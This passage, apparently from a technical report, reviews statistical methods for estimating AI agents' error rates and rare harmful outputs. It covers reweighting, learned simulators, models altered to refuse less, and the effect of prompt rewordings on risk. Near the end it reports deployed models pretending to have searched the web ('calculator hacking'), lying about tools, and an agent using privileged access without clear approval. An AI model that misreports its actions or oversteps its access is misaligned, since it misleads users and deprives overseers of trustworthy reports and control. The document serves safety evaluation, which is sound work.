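| Plain weights | −0.61 | −0.90 | 0.21 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
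| Learned predictor of future scores | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.82 |
| Learned simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Plain weights tended to rank the worst agents highest. This may be because an agent that sometimes acts at random gives every allowed action a reasonable probability, whereas a trained model may give almost none to the recorded action. More randomness can therefore raise the total weight, and so the plain estimate, while the true score falls.

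Self-normalising removes the effect of the total weight, but the correlation of 0.48 does not show that it worked. According to Liu and colleagues, a single episode usually had nearly all the weight. Other weights were too small for the computer to represent, which produced ties between estimates that happened to agree with the true order. On both ALFWorld comparisons, where this did not happen, the correlation was 0.

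The evidence for the simulator is also limited. Five of the six comparisons rank only five scores, and the sixth ranks ten. A method that ordered five agents at random would have about a 4% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.90 or more. The simulator's 95% interval in one of the ALFWorld comparisons runs from −0.91 to 1.00, and the lower ends of the other intervals fall between 0.00 and 0.23. The task was easier than most evaluators' tasks, because an agent that acts at random half the time usually does much worse than one that never does, whereas two system prompts may differ by only a few percentage points.

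### Simulating the surroundings instead

In the simulator that Liu and colleagues trained on the recorded episodes, a neural network turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. After the agent chooses an action, a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use, turns random noise step by step into the numbers for the next observation. The agent reads these and acts again. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. The final estimate is the average total reward over 32 simulated episodes.

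Errors in the simulator can build up from step to step. The simulator also steers towards observations that make the agent's later actions more probable. Liu and colleagues argue that, with a perfect model of the recorded episodes, this steering gives exactly the distribution of the new agent's episodes. Their formula multiplies by the new agent's action probabilities without dividing by the old agent's, so the result is exact only if the old agent's actions had the same total probability in every episode. In a real shop, the page that follows a click does not depend on what the agent will do next. Steering improved the rankings in a test with a single random seed, and removing it lowered the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. It could still bias the estimated scores, which rank correlations would not reveal.

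The simulator saved little or no time in these experiments. Running the real episodes took 10 to 40 minutes for each agent at each level of randomness, or 50 to 200 minutes for all five levels. Simulating the five levels took 15 to 45 minutes per random seed, after 40 to 110 minutes of training, and the researchers used five seeds. Most of the computing time went into running the language models, which simulated episodes require as much as real ones do.

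Simulation makes more sense when the real environment is expensive to use or an agent could do damage in it. One simulator could also serve many system prompts, since the part that depends on the language model needs retraining only when the model changes, but Liu and colleagues did not test different prompts. Their method needs access to the language model's internals, so it would not work through an ordinary commercial interface.

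### Where moving samples between prompts worked

Reweighting can work better if the evaluator redraws the sample while the model is still writing. Golowich and colleagues generated up to 128 replies in parallel under one prompt and, after each token, reweighted them towards a second, target prompt. They then drew a new set of partial replies in proportion to the weights, so low-weight replies disappeared and high-weight ones continued in several copies. This method, sequential Monte Carlo, consistently matched the target prompt better than multiplying the weights through to the end of each reply without redrawing.

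Golowich and colleagues prove that the error is at most H × √(C/N) for replies of H tokens and N parallel copies, if the weights are exact and no token is more than C times as probable under the target prompt as under the original. The number of copies needed to keep this bound fixed therefore grows with the square of the reply length instead of exponentially. They note that C is extremely large for real prompts, although the average log ratio per token did predict the error in their tests.

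However, this method does not reuse a finished batch, because each new prompt keeps different partial replies and the model has to write new continuations for them. Running the model under the new prompt would be easier, and Golowich and colleagues chose the task only because they could check the answer. For an agent, each copied partial episode would also need its own copy of the environment.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, successfully reweighted finished outputs, but these were short programs. Their method tries to identify an unknown program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It prompts a language model with the examples so far, and the model writes candidate programs. A candidate that contradicts an example gets a weight of 0. Otherwise, its weight is its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability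 under the current one. The method uses these weights to choose the next input to query, and has the model write new candidates when the effective sample size gets too low.

The method needed significantly fewer examples with these weights than with equal weights. The ratios covered only the code, not the reasoning the model wrote before it, yet they did about as well as exact ratios. Choosing a useful question requires less accurate weights than estimating an error rate does, and the method can request more examples if the first ones are inconclusive.

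Reinforcement learning can tolerate poor weights for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues trained models on rollouts from older versions of themselves, which saves the time spent waiting for fresh ones. With rollouts up to ten updates old, the effective sample size collapsed first, and then accuracy dropped sharply. Clipping the weights at 8 delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Making each update smaller when the effective sample size was low, together with a change that reduced the variance of the updates, kept training stable even with rollouts 128 updates old. An evaluator who has to report an error rate can't compensate for poor weights by making updates smaller. In a test with up to five tool calls per rollout, a model trained on slightly old rollouts scored 27.8% on a maths exam after 169 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7% after 420 GPU-hours with fresh rollouts.

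Some training methods avoid large products by weighting each token separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* to imitate sampling at another temperature, and report better results on reasoning tests. In evaluation, weighting each step separately can cause severe bias. For example, the agent with twenty tool calls makes an error when eight or more calls fail. If an evaluator reweights its test runs from a 10% to a 30% call failure rate by averaging the twenty ratios instead of multiplying them, the expected estimate of the agent's error rate is 0.07%, while the true rate is 22.8%.

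### A comparison at equal cost

For many conditions, theory recommends drawing one batch from a blend of all of them, but neither Landesberg and Narayan nor Liu and colleagues tested this design. Landesberg and Narayan recorded replies from a single configuration, so the weights lacked the upper limit that a blend provides. Blending also reduces the harm from scoring errors. If two configurations are identical but the log ratios between them have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.16 nats, the effective sample size is about 83% of the batch when each configuration supplies half, compared with 26% when one supplies it all.

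A useful test could start with 20 versions of a system prompt and 50 rollouts under each. The evaluator would score all 1,000 rollouts under all 20 prompts, estimate each prompt's error rate from the whole batch, and compare these estimates with error rates from a much larger set of fresh rollouts. Direct evaluation should get extra rollouts so that both methods use the same compute. If scoring a rollout under one prompt takes 5% of the compute needed to generate it, scoring it under all 20 doubles the total, so direct evaluation gets 100 rollouts per prompt. By the usual approximation, the shared batch would then be more precise only for prompts with a mean squared weight below 10.

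The result would probably depend on how the prompts were edited. Prompts that differ in one rarely relevant rule might share most of their rollouts, while prompts that ask for different styles might share almost none. A sensible experiment would include both kinds, along with two identical prompts to measure the scoring errors.

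## Experiments on rare harmful outputs

Reweighting can save the most runs when an evaluator is estimating the probability of a very rare event. If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt with probability p, plain sampling needs about 1/p replies to produce one, and about 100/p to estimate p with a standard error of 10% of its value. For p of one in 10,000, that is a million replies to a single prompt. Rare failures matter when a model has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure could happen about 2,500 times daily.

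The driving tests solved this problem by making traffic more dangerous and reweighting the results to match ordinary traffic. Similarly, an evaluator can alter a language model so that it misbehaves more often. Each reply's weight is then its probability under the original model (the target) divided by its probability under the altered one.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the precision of such an estimate. With n replies, the squared standard error, as a fraction of p², is

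[(1 − r) / r + χ² / r] / n

Here r is the share of the altered model's replies that are harmful. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful replies, and it is zero if the alteration makes every harmful reply more probable by the same factor. For plain sampling, r equals p and χ² is zero.

Suppose an alteration makes 60% of replies harmful, with a χ² of 2. The formula then gives a relative variance of 4/n. Plain sampling also gives 4/n if p is 20%, but 999/n if p is 0.1%. The alteration therefore reduces the number of replies needed about 250-fold when p is 0.1%, but does not reduce it when p is 20%.

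### Replies from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on five open-weight models trained to refuse harmful requests. They changed each model's activations, the numbers it passes between its layers, so that it refused less often. The requests were 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and another language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

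The researchers first measured how many harmful replies a test can miss when it samples only one reply per request. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply, always choosing the most probable token | 10,000 randomly sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
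| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a set of 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and reweighting does not correct those mistakes. To measure a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator needs a judge with a much lower false-alarm rate, or a person to check the flagged replies.

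For the main test, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 replies per request from the altered model and compared the weighted estimates with estimates from 10,000 plain replies. Most agreed closely. They report that reweighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. These figures don't include the replies they used to choose the alteration.

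The comparison is less informative for the rarest failures. At a probability of one in 10,000, the plain batch contains one harmful reply on average, and the standard error of its estimate is as large as the probability itself. The researchers also left out requests whose plain batch contained no harmful reply. If the true probability is one in 100,000, the plain batch has about a 10% chance of containing a harmful reply, and when it does, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high. The test therefore supports the method for failures somewhat more common than one in 10,000 but can't confirm much smaller estimates.

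A second test used harmless questions that might lead a model into sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making up facts). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. For each trait, Angell and colleagues used 20 questions and two models. Reweighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. As one would expect from the formula above, it helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

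### Why weights on whole replies worked here

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, reweighting recorded chat replies did no better than guessing. Angell and colleagues could choose how to sample, and they needed good overlap only for harmful replies, because harmless replies score 0 and their weights don't affect the plain weighted estimate.

They also had two ways to keep the altered model close to the target. One is blending, which draws each token from a mixture of the two models:

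q(token) = (1 − α) × q_altered(token) + α × p(token)

Here p is the target's probability and α is its share of the mixture. As in mixture sampling, this limits the weights, and no token can multiply a reply's weight by more than 1/α.

The other is switching, in which the altered model writes the first t tokens and the target writes the rest:

q(reply) = q_altered(first t tokens) × p(remaining tokens | first t tokens)

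The remaining tokens each contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the weight, so the evaluator doesn't have to compute their probabilities. This avoids the scoring errors that affected the recorded replies.

If each token from the altered model multiplies the weight by 1.05, the weight grows to about 2.3 million over a 300-token reply. If the target model generates every token after the first 20, the weight stops at 2.65. With a blend of α = 0.5 for those 20 tokens, the weight cannot exceed 2²⁰, or about a million, compared with 2³⁰⁰ if the blend is used for the whole reply. These settings are examples, because Angell and colleagues do not report the ones they used.

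A low limit on the weights does not guarantee a precise estimate of a rare event. If the true probability p of a harmful reply is one in 10,000 and half the sampled replies are harmful, the ideal weight for each harmful reply is 0.0002. In a batch of 1,000, a single harmful reply with a weight of 1 would add 0.001 to the estimate, which is ten times p. The evaluator therefore needs the harmful replies to have similar weights, as well as a limit on the largest weight.

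An early switch can work only if the opening of a reply strongly affects what follows. Liu, Didier and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activations very early in a reply can predict whether the finished text will be safe. If the altered model begins to comply with a request, the target may continue to comply.

Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, as in the lane-change tests, to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point. They tried combinations on 10% of the requests, then kept one combination per model for all the requests. A stronger alteration produced more harmful replies but moved the altered model further from the target. For all five models, the chosen combination had a lower error than the other strengths they tried.

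Angell and colleagues reused this combination for every request, but each request had its own replies, which they did not reweight to a different request, system prompt or model. They tested only single-turn conversations, with models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. They give a formula for longer conversations, in which the probabilities of the user's messages cancel and the model's ratios multiply across turns, but leave testing it to future work. In the example above, altering the first 20 tokens in each of ten turns would raise the weight to about 17,000. An evaluator could limit this by altering only one turn, much as the researchers studying driving altered only critical moments, but would need to know which turn matters.

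### Rarer events and other sampling methods

Yang and colleagues show that the efficiency gains can be much larger for rarer events. They change the model's parameters instead of its activations, training it to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training.

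The estimates were still rough. With 128 GPT-2 replies per estimate and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, which may be all a safety decision requires. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust the training penalty, but warn that nobody can tell from the observed weights whether the batch missed other ways the event can happen.

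Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without an altered model. They use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text is a random revision of the previous one. At each step, they cut the current text at a random point and have the original model rewrite everything after the cut. For texts of equal length, they accept the new version with probability

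min(1, exp(−λ × [new score − old score]))

where the score measures the property of interest and λ sets how strongly the chain favours low or high scores. They ran chains with several values of λ and combined the results.

The original model's token probabilities cancel in this method, so the final weight depends only on the text's score. This prevents small differences between tokens from multiplying over a long text. It also lets the evaluator work without log-probabilities, using only a model that can continue a partly written text. However, successive texts are similar, so they contain less information than independent ones, and the evaluator has to estimate a normalising constant for each λ.

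The main experiment used a small model that writes children's stories, with one fixed prompt and stories of 100 tokens. The researchers estimated how often the stories would be very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chains estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. One batch covered the whole range of readability scores, so an evaluator could change the threshold for "too hard" without generating more text, but each new prompt needed new chains.

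The estimates for the rarest texts were uncertain. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly their full value, although Dorman and colleagues think they are probably of the right order of magnitude. Some chains also got stuck on repetitive nonsense. The method works poorly for a yes-or-no outcome, such as safe or unsafe, because there are no intermediate values to guide the chain. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the chains found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

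Liu, Didier and colleagues also generate every token with the original model. They generate many replies in parallel and periodically group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. They then copy replies in promising groups that have few, and remove some from crowded groups. Each group keeps its total weight, so if one reply with a weight of 0.01 becomes four copies, each copy gets 0.0025. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it less precise.

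The same replies can therefore be regraded when the definition of harm changes. Regrading may fail for a batch from an altered model, because the alteration was tuned to one kind of harm and the model may rarely produce others. The driving tests had a similar problem with looser definitions of danger. An evaluator who expects to change the definition should include some replies from the original model or use alterations for several kinds of harm.

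### A harmless rewording can change the risk

Angell and colleagues also tested how much the estimated risk depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but some were shorter or used milder words.

Rewording a request often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for the same request rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. The paper's smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion, deserve little trust because a small batch may have missed more probable harmful replies.

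Plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings led more requests to produce harmful replies. In a test of 100 requests with 100 replies each, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the riskiest rewordings for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

An evaluator should therefore not assume that an estimate for one wording applies to another. Reweighting plain replies from the original wording would not solve the problem either. Harmful replies make up 0.02% of Qwen's replies to the original request in the example but should make up 45% after reweighting, so their average weight must be 0.45 / 0.0002 = 2,250. The mean squared weight across all replies is then at least 0.45² / 0.0002, or about 1,000, even if all the harmful replies have equal weights. A batch of 1,000 plain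 replies would be about as informative as one fresh reply to the new wording, and would have an 82% chance of containing no harmful replies. Ten fresh replies to the new wording would have a 99.7% chance of containing at least one.

The same calculation works for any change of condition. If an outcome has probability a in the batch and b under the target condition, the mean squared weight is at least b²/a. An evaluator can therefore roughly estimate b from a few fresh runs and, if b²/a is large, rule out reweighting before computing any weights.

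Replies from an altered model may be easier to carry over to a new wording, because many of them are already harmful. The evaluator could compute the target's probability of each recorded reply under the new wording and divide it by the reply's probability under the model that produced it. However, switching no longer makes the later factors equal to 1, since the target wrote those tokens in response to the old wording. Each token therefore needs its own ratio, and the products may again become very uneven. A better design might draw replies from altered models under several wordings and divide by each reply's probability under the mixture of all of them. With 25 rewordings per request, this could save a lot of sampling, but neither Angell and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested it.

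### Rare behaviour across many inputs

Some earlier studies varied the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random inputs from eight distributions and estimated how often a small model would give a particular token the highest probability. The model always chose its most probable token, so only the input was random. Each position in the input had its own known distribution, so the original probability of any input was the product of its tokens' probabilities.

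The experiments tested tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution, and each method then had only about 65,000 model calls to estimate them. The two most accurate methods searched for inputs likely to produce the token, then reweighted them to correct for the search. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated were less accurate, but still better than plain sampling.

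These weighted estimates depend on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often finds none for the rarest tokens, which makes the estimate zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

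*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks the search into stages. It estimates how often prompts reach a moderately severe behaviour, then how often those prompts reach a worse one, and multiplies the results. Six stages with a probability of 10% each would give a combined probability of one in a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast the risk of the worst query among many from the risks of a smaller sample. A query's risk is its probability p of producing the behaviour, which they convert to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones. For example, if one query in 100 has a risk of at least one in a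 million and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 10,000, the line predicts that one in 100,000 has a risk of at least 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Measuring each query's risk by repeated sampling took a lot of computation, so most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which misses other harmful answers. They suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the full risk with less computation, and Angell and colleagues' method does this.

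Angell and colleagues then used their own estimates to predict the worst risk among new queries. If a share s of queries exceeds some risk threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries does too is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 2% and n = 100, that is 87%. They estimated these shares from 30% of the reworded requests, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. The split was random, so both parts probably contained rewordings of the same requests, which makes the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

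Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that ordinary users may start using it in new settings. Testing more queries from the original distribution would not correct for either change.

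## Reweighting by task mix, with evidence from real use

Forecasts from a sample of queries can go wrong when users start sending a different mix. If only the proportions change, the correction is simple, because each rollout's weight has a single factor. The evaluator sorts the recorded rollouts into categories, finds the error rate in each, and averages these rates using the new shares:

estimated error rate = Σₖ sₖ eₖ

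sₖ is category k's share of the new deployment, and eₖ is the category's error rate in the recorded batch. This gives the same answer as the earlier method, which weights each rollout by its category's share of the new deployment divided by that category's share of the batch.

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. A pollster whose sample has too few young people can average the answers within each age group, then weight each average by that group's share of the population. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) builds on the method to estimate the quality of deployed language models from users' ratings. Machine learning researchers usually call this kind of change covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common while the outcomes for any given input stay the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on the subject used weights to fit a model for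 the new inputs.

### One batch, three types of task

Suppose a shop tested its assistant in 10,000 rollouts covering order questions, address changes and returns. It now wants to know how the assistant will do in January, when most customers are returning presents.

| Task | Share of test | Share in January | Error rate | Weight | Errors in test | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
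| Address changes | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.333 | 30 | 10 |
| Returns | 20% | 80% | 5% | 4 | 100 | 400 |

The error rate rises from 2.3% in the test to 4.3% in January. The mean squared weight is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.3 + 0.8²/0.2, or about 3.25. By the usual approximation, the batch therefore gives an estimate as precise as one from about 3,070 fresh January rollouts, regardless of rollout length. Taking outcomes into account reduces that number to about 2,700, and the standard error is 0.39 percentage points.

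The shop can reweight the same batch to match any other mix of the three tasks. The worst case is a deployment with only returns, because the estimate can then use only the 2,000 returns in the batch. If the January estimate is too imprecise, nearly all of the shop's additional rollouts should be returns. Another 2,000 returns would lower the standard error to 0.28 points, which would otherwise take about 5,400 fresh rollouts from the January mix.

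Evaluators sometimes apply only part of the correction, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 to limit large weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best amount of correction depends on unknown features of the problem. A power of one half would give 3.3% here. No weight exceeds 4, so the shop has little reason to accept that much bias.

*CORA* (2026), a method for controlling the risk of phone-operating agents, finds the new shares by counting how often each app appears in recent ungraded use. It also limits how large or small the weights can be. For the shop, counting task types in 500 January requests would be accurate enough, since the uncertainty in the shares would contribute a standard error of only 0.06 points.

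### Changes inside a category

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) writes the assumption behind these categories as an equation in which the mix of task profiles changes but the distribution of outcomes within each profile does not. Real categories may be less stable, especially for rare harmful replies, where even a harmless rewording can change the risk by orders of magnitude.

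Suppose a fifth of the returns in the test involve several items. The assistant makes an error in 15% of these and 2.5% of the others, which gives the 5% in the table. If half of January's returns involve several items, the error rate for returns becomes 8.75% and the overall rate becomes 7.3%. The reweighted estimate is still 4.3%, and its effective sample size is still 3,070.

The bias of 3 points is the share of returns in January (0.8) times the increase in the proportion with several items (0.3) times the gap in error rates (12.5 points). Omitting a feature therefore causes bias only if the feature becomes more or less common within the category and also affects the error rate. Adding predicted outcomes may not solve the problem, because omitting a relevant variable can bias both the weights and the predictions (*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

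Splitting returns into two categories removes the bias in this example but reduces precision. Returns with several items make up 4% of the test and 40% of January's requests, so they get a weight of 10. The effective sample size falls to about 1,980, and the standard error rises to 0.73 points. With 10,000 rollouts, removing the bias is well worth the loss of precision, but with fewer than about 400, the three original categories would typically give a smaller error despite their bias. If the shop used τ-bench's 115 retail tasks as separate categories, 10,000 rollouts would provide only about 87 per category.

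Categories can also be based on difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different styles, but the successful rewrites could include too many easy questions. It therefore grouped the questions by their average score across all the tested models and restored each group's original share. Averaging across models keeps one model's weakness from making a question look hard. This method needs recorded scores for the original version of each question. A new customer's request has none, so the shop would have to judge its difficulty from the text.

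A small fresh sample from the new deployment can test whether the categories are good enough. With 200 January rollouts, the shop would have about an even chance of detecting the difference between 4.3% and 7.3% at the usual 5% significance level. With 500, the chance would be about 80%, but a bias of 1 point would still usually go unnoticed. Reading 200 of January's returns would take less computation and would clearly show that more of them involve several items, but readers would find only the differences they thought to look for. The error rate in fresh rollouts reflects all the differences.

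Records from real use can also be unrepresentative within a category, because users often leave feedback when something broke. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployment whose estimated quality was 34% based on user ratings and 83% after correction. Reweighting the categories cannot remove this bias when failures are overrepresented within each one.

### Predicting one benchmark from another

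The simplest published use of the formula adjusts old scores for a change in a benchmark. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers fixed faulty tasks in Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, which changed the number of puzzles in each family. To compare models trained on the old and new versions, they averaged the old models' recorded accuracy across families, weighting each family by its new number of puzzles and leaving out crosswords. They call the comparison approximate because they did not run the old models on the corrected puzzles, so the size of the error is unknown.

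In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reweighted recorded scores on one set of coding tasks to predict a model's average score on another, then checked the prediction. They didn't generate any new replies to make the prediction. One set was BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks, and the other combined HumanEval and EvoEval, with 992. To compute the weights, they turned each prompt into a list of 768 numbers rather than using categories, fitted a probability model to each set, and took the ratio of the two probabilities. They also clipped the largest 10% of the weights.

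For four CodeLlama models, the predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution. Predictions of the share of tasks solved were tested on only one model, and the errors were 2.2 points in one direction and 2.1 in the other.

These errors are small, but the two sets probably had similar averages to begin with. Linear regression, one of the paper's comparison methods, has exactly equal and opposite errors in the two directions. For one model, it predicts 3.4 points too low from BigCodeBench and 3.4 points too high in the other direction. Using one set's plain average to predict the other would produce this pattern. If the regression did this, the plain averages differed by only about 1.75 points, and reweighting reduced the error to 1.1. The two errors for the share of tasks solved are also nearly equal and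 opposite, which suggests that the weights barely changed that estimate.

Accuracy also depended on having many prompts. With 100 from each set, errors averaged about 10 points and reached 17. Shi, Jiang and colleagues warn that overlap may be poor between different domains or languages, and their two sets covered similar coding tasks. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that reweighting can predict scores on a much harder or easier benchmark than the recorded one.

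### Forecasts compared with real conversations

Users' requests can differ from one another much more than these benchmarks do. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They compared sets of prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score where values near 0 mean the sets are very different. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between regions such as California and Tokyo. Matching the shares of a few broad topics may not make one region's conversations representative of another's.

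OpenAI has compared forecasts made from old conversations with what its models later did in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues were forecasting the behaviour of new models, so they generated new replies instead of reweighting old ones. They took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real conversations the same way.

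Over three releases, the forecasts predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They predicted the size of the rates less reliably. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but assuming no change is bound to work badly there, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

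The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from using old conversations. They had GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations from the previous model's deployment and to conversations from its own, with the same simulated tools and grading. The rates for the two sets differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. Some of this difference may come from the earlier replies in each conversation, which different models had written. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulation and the real system, so changing the task weights would not correct them.

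A factor of 2.5 still matters, and reweighting by topic might reduce it, but the researchers did not try this. A laboratory could test it by taking one model's graded replies from one month, reweighting them to match the next month's mix of topics, and comparing the result with the graded replies from that second month. The test would need only replies the model had already given to users. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, so there should be changes to predict. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, so the test should use months in which the prompt stayed the same.

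Older public conversations give less accurate forecasts than recent ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent conversations for three of these models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent conversations.

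The raw errors of the WildChat forecasts were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An evaluator could give the greetings less weight, but reweighting cannot add the long, tool-using runs that WildChat mostly lacks.

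OpenAI's reports on later models contain less complete checks. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its estimates as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI improved the simulation and had GPT-5.5 write new replies in its own past conversations. The resulting rates of disallowed content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2. This tests the simulation but not a forecast for a new mix of users, because both rates come from the same deployment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecast because it had changed the simulation too much.

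For coding agents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own employees, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety outside the company, where the mix of tasks is different. Reweighting could correct for this difference if, for example, employees ask for more debugging than customers do, but it could not correct for differences in access within the same type of task. Some of Astra's misbehaviour involved using privileged access without clear approval, which a debugging agent can do only if it has such access.
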